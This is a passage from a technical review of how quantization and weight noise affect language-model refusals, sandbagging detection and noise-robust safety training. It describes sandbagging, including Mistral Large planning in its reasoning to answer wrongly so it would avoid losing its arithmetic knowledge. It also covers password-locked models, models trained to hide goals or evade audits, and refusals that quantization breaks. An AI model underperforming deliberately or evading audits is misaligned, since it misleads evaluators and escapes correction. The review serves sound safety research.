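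Ordinary quality checks might not reveal these shifts. Of the 4-bit formats Kaya tested on all three models, MXFP4 reduced the likelihood of Qwen2.5-3B's original replies the most, but it didn't shift the model's forced-start compliance. Applying half the default error to Llama-3.2-3B barely changed its likelihoods but lowered its compliance by 5.8 points.

### Which refusals flip

*A First-Order Theory of Decision Flips Under Post-Training Quantization* (Razan and Shivam, 2026) compared isotropic noise with real 4-bit quantization error by measuring the refusal margin at the first token of a reply. According to Kaya's summary, the noise model predicted fewer decision flips than occurred, and the refusals that broke were those with the smallest margins in the original model. The second finding fits the threshold account, in which a refusal fails once its margin reaches zero.

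*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) gives a formula for such flips in reward models, which score replies for use in training. If quantization adds Gaussian error with standard deviation s to a decision's margin m, then

P(flip) = Φ(−|m|/s)

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution, so a decision with a margin of 2s flips 2.3% of the time. Across 30 combinations of model and quantization method, at least 88.9% of flips had margins below 2s. In four further tests the formula predicted too many flips, the opposite of Razan and Shivam's result. The comparisons differ, however, because *The Vulnerability Window* takes s from the real quantization error, while Razan and Shivam also had to predict how far weight noise would move the margins.

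Quantization may produce extra flips by weakening many decisions at once. Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026), whose study of sixteen models Kaya cites, found that quantization shrinks margins instead of adding random noise. Shrinking alone can't flip a refusal, because a positive margin stays positive, but it makes it easier for other errors to do so. A refusal with a margin of 2s would flip 8.1% of the time instead of 2.3% if rounding also shrank its margin by 30%.

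Weak margins also seem to explain flips in other kinds of decision. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) tested a decision model on questions with fixed answers. The original version gave its top answer a probability below 70% on 16.3% of questions. Those questions accounted for 90% of the flips under Q4_K_M and all of the flips under an 8-bit format. However, another 4-bit build flipped an answer that the original had given with 96.9% confidence.

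### Flips that cancel out

Quantization can change many of a model's decisions to refuse or answer without changing its refusal rate, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. If 10% of test prompts switch from refused to answered and another 10% switch from answered to refused, the refusal rate stays the same although a fifth of the decisions changed. In general, the share of decisions that change is the sum of these two percentages, while the refusal rate changes only by their difference.

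Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, report both quantities for eight models with at most 1.7 billion weights. They used all 520 AdvBench requests and a corrected search for refusal phrases. Their percentages imply these counts for a 4-bit format called NF4:

| Model | Change in non-refusals | Newly answered | Newly refused |
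|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B | +18.5 points | 121 | 25 |
| Gemma-3-1B | +6.2 points | 62 | 30 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −1.0 point | 11 | 16 |

The average almost completely hides the changes in Qwen2.5-0.5B, but it shows that the changes in SmolLM2-1.7B were far from symmetrical. Averages can also hide changes in tests of social bias. In *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, Hua, Lotfi and Chen found that up to 21% of responses flipped between biased and unbiased while the overall score stayed the same. Uncertain responses were 3 to 11 times more likely to change than confident ones.

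Replies can also flip without quantization. When Kaya sampled replies at random instead of always taking the most likely token, two runs of the original Llama-3.2-3B disagreed on 18.9% of forced-start prompts. A run of the original and a run of the 4-bit build disagreed on 19.4%. The excess of 0.5 points was not statistically significant, nor was the 3.0-point excess for Qwen2.5-3B.

Even without random sampling, the way software groups prompts can change whether a model refuses them. Abbas and colleagues tested LLM.int8(), an 8-bit method that also rounds activations, by sending the same AdvBench prompts in a different order, which changed which prompts were processed together. This flipped 35 refusal labels for SmolLM2-1.7B, compared with one at 16 bits. The overall refusal rate hardly changed because fifteen flips went one way and twenty the other. NF4 rounds only the weights, and regrouping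 the inputs changed at most 0.4% of its answers on a separate multiple-choice test.

An experimenter can handle both problems by counting the prompts that flip from refusal to compliance after quantization and those that flip the other way, then making the same counts between runs of the unquantized model. The counts from the unquantized model show how many flips to expect without quantization. The difference between the two directions after quantization shows whether the model has become more or less likely to refuse.

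### How much safety changes in practice

In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) audited 51 combinations of model and quantization format, covering six models with up to about 7 billion weights. A combination is a "hidden danger" if its quality scores fall by no more than 2 points but its refusals fall by at least 10. Formats whose names begin with Q are for llama.cpp, and the number in the name is the nominal bits per weight. GPTQ and AWQ both use sample text to decide how to round the weights.

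| Format | Builds | Hidden dangers | Largest change in refusal, by judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 0 | 2.6 points |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 points |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 | 8.2 points |
| Q2_K | 6 | 1 | 16.4 points |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 5 | 3 | 56.8 points |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 6 | 4 | 51.4 points |

Within the llama.cpp formats, the largest change grows as the number of bits falls, as it would if random noise increased. AWQ and GPTQ don't follow this pattern, since they produced far larger changes at 4 bits than Q2_K did at 2. Kadadekar also found that, under these two methods, neurons that respond differently to harmful and harmless prompts received 1.39 times as much rounding error as other neurons. This excess didn't distinguish the dangerous builds from the rest, so it can't explain which ones lost their refusals.

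The most extreme results may not be due to lower precision alone. Llama-3.2-1B's refusal fell by 62 points under AWQ and 68 under GPTQ, but one of its quality scores rose by more than 8 points in both cases. Rounding shouldn't improve a model that much, so something else may have changed between the builds. Abbas and colleagues quantized Llama-3.2-1B with NF4 and found a change of only 0.4 points on AdvBench. The difference could be due to the format, the test setup or both.

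*The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) also used AWQ for its 4-bit builds, but attack success stayed level or fell in seven of nine models. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (2025) tested 66 quantized variants of four models and found no method that was consistently safest. The quantization format therefore doesn't reliably predict the effect on refusals, even though different methods tend to damage the same ordinary text. *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of 3-bit and 4-bit methods and found that their errors on web text had an average correlation of 0.82.

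The average effect across models is much smaller than the worst cases. Abbas and colleagues used human labels to correct their automated measures, and estimate that 4-bit rounding raised harmful compliance by 2.6 points across their eight models. Their search for refusal phrases had shown refusals falling by 4.7 points, but about 1.1 points of that drop came from detection errors and 1.0 from replies that neither refused nor caused harm. The estimate assumes that the human labels apply equally well before and after rounding. If that assumption is modestly wrong, the increase could disappear or double.

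Models with weaker refusals seem to lose more safety when quantized. In Prasad and Pal's study, the clearest decline was in SmolLM3-3B, the weakest model before quantization, whose attack success rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. In Abbas and colleagues' study, Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 99.8% of AdvBench requests at 16 bits and only 0.8 points fewer at 4 bits. This small drop is consistent with large refusal margins, at least for requests as blunt as AdvBench's.

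## Does weight noise expose behavior that a model was trained to hide?

Weight noise sometimes exposes hidden behavior. It can raise the test score of a model that was deliberately answering below its ability. The effect is strong when a prompt causes the underperformance, but much less reliable when training causes it.

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. It matters because developers and governments use capability tests to decide what precautions a model needs. To study it, researchers build password-locked models, which they fine-tune to answer badly unless the prompt contains a password. Supplying the password shows how much ability the model is hiding. Weight noise can expose that ability only if it disrupts the underperformance more than it damages the ability.

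### Noise that raises test scores

Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) tested the idea in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, which they presented at NeurIPS 2025. They raised the noise scale σ from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001 and measured accuracy at each step. They ran five sweeps, each with new random noise, and divided the best accuracy by the accuracy without noise. A result of 2 means the best noisy copy was twice as accurate as the original model.

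Most of the sandbagging models were prompted to answer incorrectly, and two were password-locked. For comparison, the same models were also tested with an ordinary prompt or with the password. The table shows selected results. AI2 consists of school science questions, and WMDP tests hazardous knowledge.

| Model | Test | Ratio, ordinary | Ratio, sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | WMDP | 1.07 | 1.18 |
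| Llama-3-8B | MMLU | 1.06 | 1.45 |
| Llama-3-8B | GSM8K | 1.14 | 1.80 |
| Mistral-7B | WMDP | 1.05 | 2.48 |
| Phi-3-medium | AI2 | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | MMLU | 1.03 | 1.56 |
| Mistral-7B, password-locked | WMDP | 1.01 | 3.12 |
| DeepSeek-7B, password-locked | GSM8K | 1.00 | 5.00 |

The ratio was higher for the sandbagging version in every combination of model and test. A single sweep beat the best ordinary result 61% of the time for Llama-3-8B, 79% for Phi-3-small, 81% for Mistral-7B with a sandbagging prompt, 96% for Phi-3-mini, 97% for Phi-3-medium and 100% for the password-locked Mistral-7B. With five sweeps, a simple classifier given only the ratio distinguished sandbagging from ordinary models 96% of the time, including models absent from its training data.

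The ratio describes the best of about 500 noisy copies. It can't fall below 1, because each sweep includes σ = 0, and chance alone can raise it slightly above 1. So the table shows no decline for the ordinary models, even though enough noise ruins them.

The largest ratios also partly reflect very low starting scores. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a ratio of 10.29 means Phi-3-medium began below 10%. Guessing among four options would score about 25%, so noise that merely scrambled the model's answers would have more than doubled its accuracy without recovering any knowledge.

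GSM8K avoids this problem because the model has to work out a number, which it is unlikely to guess. Accuracy rose there too, so noise recovered some real ability. But GSM8K had the lowest success rate for single sweeps, at 58%, and the ratio of 5.00 for DeepSeek-7B has a standard error of 1.67.

### Mistral Large

Tice and colleagues also tested a model that nobody had told to underperform. They asked Mistral Large, which has about 120 billion weights, to do its best on 30 GSM8K problems. Before each problem, the prompt included a developer's note stating that a score above 5% in arithmetic would block the model's deployment and lead the developers to remove its arithmetic knowledge. The model got about 20 problems right. Its written reasoning included a plan to give wrong answers to stay below the threshold.

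Two noisy copies solved all 30 problems, which is unlikely to be luck. If each answer had an independent two-in-three chance of being right, a copy would solve all 30 about five times in a million, and the chance that at least one of 500 copies would do so is about 0.3%. Neither of the two successful copies mentioned the incentive in the note, so their reasoning changed too.

However, the model also returned to full performance without any noise when the experimenters deleted a short remark about monitoring from the prompt. The result therefore shows that noise can break a fragile sandbagging strategy, but not that it would break one that training had made robust. It is also a single case, which the team didn't repeat because of the cost.

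### Why might suppression be more fragile than ability?

Tice and colleagues propose that noise sometimes disrupts the mechanism behind underperformance while leaving the underlying ability partly intact. A simple model makes the condition explicit. Let A be the share of questions a model could answer if it tried, and S the share of those that it deliberately gets wrong. Ignoring lucky guesses,

accuracy = A(1 − S)

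An ordinary model has S = 0, so noise that reduces A can only lower its score. In a sandbagging model, noise raises the score if it reduces S enough to outweigh the loss in A. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Model | A | S | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no noise | 80% | 0% | 80% |
| Ordinary, with noise | 70% | 0% | 70% |
| Sandbagging, no noise | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Sandbagging, with noise | 70% | 10% | 63% |
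| Sandbagging, with noise, on a task that noise disrupts more | 40% | 10% | 36% |

In the last row, noise removes most of the sandbagging, but the score still falls. Tice and colleagues acknowledge this limit and expect weaker results on harder tests, where noise may easily damage the ability itself. A flat or falling score therefore doesn't rule out sandbagging.

Later work supports the idea that suppression and ability are separate. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026) found that early layers write a signal to sandbag along a single axis of the model's activations, and that a later layer reads it before the answer is determined. Resetting that axis to its honest value at one layer restored full ability in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, whether the sandbagging came from a prompt, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning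 or circuit breaking, a training method that makes a password lock harder to undo.

A separate mechanism isn't necessarily fragile, though, because random noise could easily have little effect along a single axis. As with refusals, the outcome should depend on the margin, which here is how much the sandbagging signal outweighs the model's tendency to answer correctly. Prompted sandbagging may have a small margin because one instruction has to overcome a tendency that training has built up over many examples.

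### Stronger password locks

A password lock tests trained behavior better than an instruction does, because the suppression is in the weights. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) trained two password-locked versions of Llama-3.3-70B, named Cedar and Oak. Cedar learned to imitate the output probabilities of a weaker model, so its mistakes looked natural.

Noise helped only slightly. The average improvement ratio was 1.094 on tasks where the models sandbagged and 1.038 on tasks where they performed well. The difference was statistically significant but inconsistent across tasks. The same method gave a ratio of about 2 for models that were only prompted to sandbag.

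That gap arises partly because the locked models had less hidden ability to recover. On the five tasks where the password raised accuracy by more than 5 points, it multiplied accuracy by 1.2 to 1.9, and noise could hardly have done much better. On two of these tasks, noise multiplied Cedar's accuracy by up to 1.25, about as much as the password did. On average, however, noise recovered far less than the password.

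Taylor and colleagues also found that noise doesn't distinguish deliberate from accidental underperformance. The ratio rose with how far a model scored below the original Llama-3.3-70B (r = 0.74), and the trend was similar with and without the password. Some of this correlation is expected because both the drop and the ratio are calculated from the score without noise, so both look larger if that score is low by chance. Even so, a rise in accuracy under noise is at best a reason to investigate further.

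Fine-tuning worked much better. Training on one correct demonstration of a task brought both models to at least their password-unlocked performance wherever they had been sandbagging.

Results from 2026 also depend on how the model was locked. *Designing Deceptive Model Organisms that Successfully Evade Auditing* (Duddu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that weight noise brought ordinary password-locked Qwen2.5 models to an average accuracy of 69% on the hidden tasks, compared with at most 1% for models trained to resist such methods. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower accuracy even with ordinary locks. Noise brought password-locked Mistral models to about 15.5%, and it recovered almost nothing after circuit breaking.

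That figure may be compatible with the ratio of 3.12 for a password-locked Mistral model in the earlier table. For example, a model whose accuracy rises from 5% to 15% has tripled its score but still performs far below its full ability. Studies should report the recovered accuracy next to the accuracy with the password, because the ratio alone can make a small recovery look large.

Niyigaba and colleagues also tried more targeted damage on four larger models prompted to sandbag. They switched off the attention heads (small units within the attention layers) whose activity became least coordinated with that of related heads during sandbagging. This recovered more ability than switching off randomly chosen heads did on average in all 16 comparisons, and it lowered honest accuracy by at most 1.25 points. Random damage can therefore disrupt sandbagging, but less efficiently than targeted damage.

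### Secrets, reflexes and strategies

Researchers have also used noise to look for hidden motives and facts, usually by adding it to activations instead of weights. Clymer, Juang and Field (2024) compared this to intoxicating a suspect. Their paper, *Poser*, describes fine-tuning 36 versions of LLaMA-13B to choose actions in role-play scenarios. Half always chose the harmless action, and the other half misbehaved when they were unlikely to get caught. The task was to tell the two kinds apart using only scenarios in which both behaved well.

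Adding noise at a middle layer made the misbehaving models much more likely to choose the harmful action, while the other models barely changed. Comparing these changes identified the misbehaving model in 98% of 324 pairs. Because the pairs reuse the same 36 models, they provide less evidence than 324 independent pairs would. The result could also be explained by the misbehaving models having a weaker preference for the safe action over the harmful one, since only they had been trained to choose the harmful action in some scenarios.

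Activation noise has been less successful at making models disclose things in their own words. It made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct more likely to admit that it had followed a hint when answering a math question. But noise did not improve a password-locked DeepSeek model's performance on competition mathematics when the model always chose the most likely token. When the model sampled its answers at random, even the best of 100 noise vectors helped only a little. Noise also did not help the model find good answers to learn from in further training.

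Another test used a model that had learned to hide its goal. At the most effective strength tested, activation noise increased the share of answers that revealed the goal from 0.1–0.2% to only about 0.7%.

One possible explanation is that noise might disrupt a chain of reasoning more easily than an automatic response. This model's training had included attempts to extract its secret, which may have taught it to avoid the subject automatically. Mistral Large, by contrast, read the note, worked out the consequences and then chose a wrong answer.

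The distinction fits those two cases but not all the evidence. Password-locked models are trained directly to underperform, so their behavior is also closer to a reflex than a strategy, yet noise has unlocked several of them. How thoroughly training reinforced the behavior may matter as much as whether the model reasons about it.

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd et al., 2025) tested three more kinds of secret. Versions of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.3 70B were trained to use a secret word, a coded instruction or the user's gender while denying any knowledge of it. Activation noise alone was largely ineffective. The small gains came mainly from less coherent text that happened to contain clues, such as gendered emojis. Sometimes the noisy model also ignored the question and gave a hint instead of refusing. Writing the first words of the model's reply for it worked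 far better, succeeding more than 90% of the time for the coded instruction and the user's gender.

### Can sensitivity to noise reveal a misaligned model?

The tests above look for a particular change, such as more correct answers or more harmful choices. A more general detector would only need to measure how easily a model's behavior changes. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, tried this with local volume, Scherlis and Belrose's measure of the size of the region in weight space where a network's outputs stay nearly the same. The group reasoned that a model that was strategizing in complicated ways might be more sensitive to weight noise and so have a smaller local volume.

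EleutherAI tested the idea on models from the Poser benchmark. It moved the weights in random directions and measured how far they had to go in each before the KL divergence from the original outputs reached a small target, such as 0.01. The misaligned models were slightly less sensitive than the aligned ones, the opposite of the prediction, and the measure separated the two groups poorly. Large activation noise did separate them, as in the original study. The two methods still gave different results when EleutherAI scored both with KL divergence and confined the weight noise to the same layer as the activation noise.

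The size of the disturbance may explain part of the discrepancy. A KL divergence of 0.01 is far too small a change in probabilities to reverse a confident choice. In EleutherAI's replication, misaligned models stood out only under much stronger activation noise. Local volume may therefore reflect the curvature near the original weights but not a hidden option that becomes likely only farther away. Testing this would require weight noise strong enough to change the models' choices.

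Local volume did no better at detecting unusual inputs, which a model handles by an abnormal mechanism. EleutherAI scored each method by the probability that it ranks an unusual input above a normal one, so chance is 0.5. Treating inputs with small local volumes as unusual scored 0.38, or 0.62 with the ranking reversed. A more elaborate version scored 0.57, and the best method based on activations scored 0.76. EleutherAI concluded that the approach wasn't competitive and had no plans to continue with it.

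### Does the explanation apply to refusals?

Refusal resembles sandbagging because the model has an ability it doesn't use. If noise always damaged the suppression of an ability before the ability itself, moderate noise should make a safety-tuned model answer harmful requests competently. This happened with LLaMA2-7B-chat at one point along a random direction in weight space, but more often refusals either held or weakened along with general ability.

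Both Tice and colleagues and Liu and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which allows a rough comparison. In one of Tice and colleagues' tests, noise raised the sandbagging model's MMLU score most at σ = 0.0012. If Liu and colleagues' noise levels are in thousandths, as seems likely, noise of σ = 0.001 raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's attack success rate by only 3 to 4 points. However, the MMLU result is the best of hundreds of noisy copies, and the refusal result wasn't selected this way. A fair test would search equally hard for noise that makes the model comply with harmful requests, and check that its answers are still competent.

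Refusals may also withstand noise better than prompted sandbagging does. A sandbagging prompt counteracts the model's tendency to answer correctly, so noise that weakens the prompt's influence lets the model answer correctly again. In a safety-tuned model, the trained tendency is to refuse, and the harmful request counteracts it. Noise that weakens the request's influence could therefore leave the refusal in place.

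The evidence for fragility is therefore strongest for sandbagging that depends on a prompt. Noise has often broken simple password locks too, though how much ability it recovers varies widely between models. It recovered little from Cedar and Oak on average, and secrets and locks with training against extraction have mostly withstood it. Suppression is more fragile than ability in some models, but the evidence doesn't show that this is a general rule or that it applies to safety tuning.

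## Can safety tuning be trained to withstand noise?

Training can make a network tolerate more noise in its weights with little loss of performance. Experiments show this clearly for a small model's ability to predict text. The evidence for refusals is weaker, because most of the measured improvement comes from extra safety training of the ordinary kind and very little from the steps added to resist noise. It is also uncertain how much resisting noise helps a model resist fine-tuning.

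### Training on a neighborhood

Ordinary training lowers a loss f(θ) at a single point in weight space. Neighborhood-averaged training lowers the average loss of the noisy models around that point:

f_σ(θ) = E[f(θ + σv)]

Here v is isotropic noise with a standard deviation of 1. For small σ, the loss of one noisy model is approximately

f(θ + σv) ≈ f(θ) + σ∇f·v + (σ²/2)vᵀHv

where H is the Hessian of f. The middle term averages to zero because v and −v are equally likely. In the last term, the products of different entries also average to zero, and each squared entry averages 1. This leaves

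f_σ(θ) ≈ f(θ) + (σ²/2)Tr(H)

Training on the average therefore adds a penalty on total curvature, which also determines how much damage isotropic noise does. The penalty doesn't depend on how the curvature is distributed across directions. A model with curvature 1 in each of 1,000 directions has the same penalty as a model with curvature 1,000 in a single direction, but a step of length 1 in the worst direction raises the loss by 0.5 in the first model and 500 in the second.

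### Refinement without gradients

Liu and colleagues apply this idea to safety tuning in three stages. They first run 100 steps of ordinary gradient training on 800 safety examples. Next they score each layer's sensitivity by perturbing that layer alone and measuring how much the safety loss rises. The score is the rise under random noise plus a weighted rise under quantization. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, layers 12, 24, 29 and 31 scored highest.

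The last stage is ten steps of zeroth-order optimization on those layers. Each step estimates the slope of the averaged loss from pairs of perturbed models:

ĝ = [f(θ + βv) − f(θ − βv)] / (2β) · v

The scale β is between 0.0001 and 0.003. If the loss is higher at θ + βv than at θ − βv, the update moves the weights against v, and otherwise it moves them along v. Each update uses eight random directions. With Gaussian directions, ĝ averages to the gradient of f_β. Liu and colleagues' appendix multiplies ĝ by d, which is correct only for directions of length 1.

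Because this stage needs no gradients, it used about a third of the memory of ordinary training and took 152 seconds, compared with 1,147 for the first stage.

### What the refinement changed

The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, measured with the HarmBench classifier. Liu and colleagues tested refinement both on all layers and on the four selected ones.

| Perturbation | Original | After safety training | Refined, all layers | Refined, selected layers |
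|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 7.0% |
| 4-bit weights | 21.0% | 9.0% | 6.7% | 9.0% |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 25.7% | 14.7% | 14.0% | 12.3% |
| Weight noise, 2 | 16.7% | 12.0% | 12.0% | 10.7% |
| Activation noise, 0.10 | 25.7% | 21.1% | 19.7% | 19.9% |

Most of the improvement comes from ordinary safety training, which also causes nearly all the loss in capability. It lowered task accuracy from 67.8% to 66.5%, and from 65.3% to 62.7% with 4-bit weights. Refinement changed accuracy by at most about half a point, both without noise and with 4-bit weights.

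Refining all layers had no effect on any of the three ASR measures at this level of weight noise, even though the method simulates weight noise. The lower figure for selected layers therefore probably has a cause other than the refinement. Liu and colleagues repeated the refinement on layers chosen by two pruning scores, which rank weights by their importance to the output. All three layer-selected versions had an ASR of 10.7% under this noise, although one of the alternatives shared no layers with Liu and colleagues' choice. Their perplexities without noise were also almost identical, and slightly higher than before refinement. All three were saved in a 16-bit number format, which could explain the shared shift.

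The gains under quantization are larger but unstable. With 4-bit weights, refining all layers reduced the number of successful attacks from about 27 to 20 out of 300, while refining the layers chosen by the pruning scores increased it to 34 and 41. These models were nearly indistinguishable before rounding, so small differences in the weights can apparently change the 4-bit ASR by several points. The evidence for the method is most consistent under activation noise. On Llama-3, refining all layers lowered all three ASR measures by 0.7 to 2.6 points at every noise level tested. In a further comparison, ten refinement steps gave a lower average ASR than ten more steps of ordinary training.

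Ordinary safety training doesn't always make refusals less sensitive to noise. For Llama-3, weight noise at level 2 raised the phrase-search attack success rate by 15.0 points before the extra training and by 7.3 points after it. For Qwen2-7B-Instruct, the increase was 6.6 points before the training and 17.6 points after it, although the noisy model still complied less often than it had before the training. Many of Qwen's newly learned refusals may have had small margins.

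### What the theorem guarantees

Liu and colleagues define a robustness gap, the average rise in loss caused by noise:

Rob_σ(θ) = f_σ(θ) − f(θ)

For small σ, the gap between f_σ and f is the curvature penalty (σ²/2)Tr(H). They prove that one refinement step lowers this gap on average if the loss and its gradient change at bounded rates, ordinary training has reached a point where the gradient is exactly zero, and the step is small enough. Where the gradient is zero, a step of size η changes f in proportion to η² but lowers f_σ in proportion to η, so the gap shrinks when η is small enough.

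A hundred steps on 800 examples are unlikely to bring the gradient to zero. If some gradient remains, a refinement step may lower f faster than f_σ, which would widen the gap. The step also responds only weakly to curvature. To leading order, the estimator averages to

∇f + (β²/2)∇Tr(H)

At β = 0.001, the curvature term is multiplied by one two-millionth, so it matters only where total curvature changes very steeply with the weights. This may be why ten steps left the models almost unchanged.

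The proof also appears to understate how noisy the estimates are. It bounds their variance by 64dβ²L⁴, where L is the steepest slope of the loss, so the bound goes to zero as β does. But for a linear loss, the variance would be d + 1 times the squared gradient for every β. The conclusion still holds for small enough steps, but the largest safe step would have to shrink roughly as 1/d. The theorem doesn't guarantee a minimum improvement, so the improvement could be negligible.

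### Enlarging the basin

Chen and colleagues average over noise from the start of pretraining. Their optimizer, GO, adds fresh isotropic noise with σ = 0.01 to the weights for each training example, computes an ordinary gradient at the noisy weights, and uses it to update the original weights. They tested GO by pretraining new versions of the small GPT-2 model described earlier.

They compared GO with AdamW, a standard optimizer, and two other methods. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) uses the gradient to find a small weight change that raises the loss, then trains the model to keep the loss low despite that change. Continuous dropout multiplies the network's activations by random factors. The table gives the loss on the original web text after noise was added to the weights or the model was fine-tuned on C4, another collection of web text. Each distance is the length of the weight change.

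| Training method | Unchanged | Noise, σ = 0.02 | Fine-tuned, distance 1.1 | Fine-tuned, distance 2.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 3.05 | 3.68 | 4.90 | 7.13 |
| SAM, stronger setting | 3.08 | 3.32 | 3.26 | 4.47 |
| Dropout, weaker setting | 3.06 | 3.25 | 6.73 | 8.89 |
| GO | 3.11 | 3.19 | 3.37 | 4.55 |

GO widened the basin. Noise at σ = 0.03 raised its loss by 0.25, about as much as half that noise raised AdamW's. Without noise, GO's loss was 0.06 higher than AdamW's, and in a longer run the difference was only 0.03. The GO model also learned the Alpaca instruction data about as fast as the AdamW model did, so the wider basin didn't make it harder to train further.

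### A guarantee for every direction

Chen and colleagues' guarantee for a smoothed model, described earlier, also has a simpler form. Moving the weights a distance D can lower the smoothed model's average score by at most

D / (σ√(2π))

where σ is the scale of the smoothing noise and the score is a share between 0 and 1. Doubling σ doubles the distance it covers, provided that the model still performs well under the larger noise. The sharper version given earlier depends on σ in the same way.

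Neither version of the guarantee reaches as far as ordinary fine-tuning moves the weights. Chen and colleagues give 0.01 as the guaranteed distance for Qwen2.5-7B. If the noisy model passes 90% of safety tests at σ = 0.003, the sharper formula guarantees a pass rate of only 2% at a distance of 0.01. Ten steps of harmful fine-tuning moved the weights 0.071. Guaranteeing even a 50% pass rate after that update would require a σ of about 0.055, more than twice the size of a typical weight (0.02). The same guarantee for Alpaca training at the higher learning rate would require a σ of about 2.5.

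The bound is this loose because it has to allow for the worst direction, and random noise typically moves the weights only about σ in that direction.

Chen and colleagues expect the problem to ease as models grow, because larger models have wider basins and need smaller changes to their weights to learn a new task. Their 32-billion-weight model had a basin nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion-weight model's, but covering the Alpaca update would require a basin about 800 times as wide.

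### Repairing a fine-tuned model

A model can also gain resistance to noise without training on noise. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* describes a repair for models that have lost refusals during fine-tuning. It raises the loss on harmful examples while limiting the rise on harmless ones. The basic update is

Δθ = H⁻¹∇L_harm

where L_harm is the loss on harmful examples and H is the Hessian of the loss on harmless ones. Multiplying by H⁻¹ shrinks the update in directions where harmless performance is sensitive and enlarges it where that performance is nearly flat. The method approximates H⁻¹ and changes only the LoRA weights.

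After fine-tuning on Dolly, Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful replies to 24.7% of AdvBench requests, and the repair reduced this to 1.5%. Its GSM8K score rose from 60.2% to 75.1%, close to the 76.4% it had before fine-tuning. The repair also raised VISAGE, the average safety margin under random perturbations, from 21.1 to 56.1, compared with 32.1 for SaLoRA, the best competing defense. The repaired model's lower harmful response rate without noise explains little of this gap, since SaLoRA's rate was only 3.4%. The study doesn't give a VISAGE score for Qwen before fine-tuning, so it's unclear how much of the original basin the repair recovered.

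The repaired model is also still vulnerable to prefilled replies. When an attacker supplied the first four tokens of a compliant reply, the repaired Llama-3.1-8B completed 63.0% of harmful requests. The rate was 78.4% without the repair and 47.4% before fine-tuning.

### Flattening only the safety-critical weights

In *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) train against the worst perturbation, but only in weights that seem important for safety. Their method, ShaPO, trains a linear classifier to distinguish safe from unsafe replies using the model's activations. It then selects the 1% of neurons whose output directions are closest to the classifier's direction. Every fifth training step, it moves the selected weights a distance r in the direction that raises the safety loss fastest and updates the model using the gradient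 at that point.

To second order, the objective is approximately

f(θ) + r‖∇_S f‖ + (r²/2)λ_max(H_S)

where S denotes the selected weights and λ_max is the largest curvature among them. Unlike the neighborhood average, this penalizes the steepest direction instead of the total curvature. Perturbing fewer than 0.5% of the neurons accounted for over 80% of the worst-case rise in loss, which is the reason for leaving the others alone.

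However, selecting neurons has only a small advantage. The table shows the ASR of LLaMA-3-8B after training with direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer one reply to another. The figures come from one of the study's two judge models.

| Weights trained against perturbation | Test requests from the training dataset | Four other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6% | 28.8% |
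| Random selection | 26.9% | 28.6% |
| All | 25.6% | 26.8% |
| Safety-critical selection | 27.3% | 26.3% |

Selective training did slightly better than uniform training on the other benchmarks and worse on requests from the training dataset. ShaPO's headline ASR there is much lower (2.8%), but most of that improvement probably comes from a version of DPO designed for unreliable data, which reached 4.4% without ShaPO.

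ShaPO appears to flatten the steepest direction. The largest curvature was 6.2, compared with 9.5 for the data-robust version of DPO. Under a quadratic loss, that would let the selected weights move about 23% further before the loss rose by the same amount. ShaPO roughly doubled the training time for LLaMA-3-8B. The safety experiments tested unfamiliar requests and mislabeled training data, but not whether the flatter model still refuses harmful requests after weight noise or harmful fine-tuning. Fine-tuning could also bypass the protected weights, as Wei and colleagues suggested.

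### Does resistance to noise protect against fine-tuning?

In principle, lowering total curvature should give some protection. If no curvature is negative, the curvature in any one direction can't exceed the total, so a small enough total makes every direction safe. But training can also greatly reduce the total by flattening many directions while leaving the most curved one unchanged.

GO provides the best evidence that protection against noise carries over to fine-tuning. It roughly doubled the noise GPT-2 could tolerate. During fine-tuning on C4, mathematics and code, the GO model's weights could also move two to four times as far as the AdamW model's before web-text loss rose by the same amount. In a longer run, fine-tuning on Alpaca raised web-text loss by 0.40 for GO and 0.55 for AdamW.

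Resistance to noise doesn't reliably predict resistance to forgetting during fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues conclude that the two correspond strictly, but their own results contradict this. The weaker dropout setting withstood noise slightly better than the stronger SAM setting and much better than AdamW, yet it forgot far more than either during fine-tuning on C4. SAM was less resistant to noise than GO but forgot less at short fine-tuning distances. How a model acquired its resistance to noise therefore seems to matter.

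They also argue that random noise sets an upper limit on the damage from benign fine-tuning, because fine-tuning is meant to improve the model. This can't be true for changes of equal length. Fine-tuning the AdamW model on C4 changed its weights by a length of 1.1 and did about as much damage as random noise of length 290.

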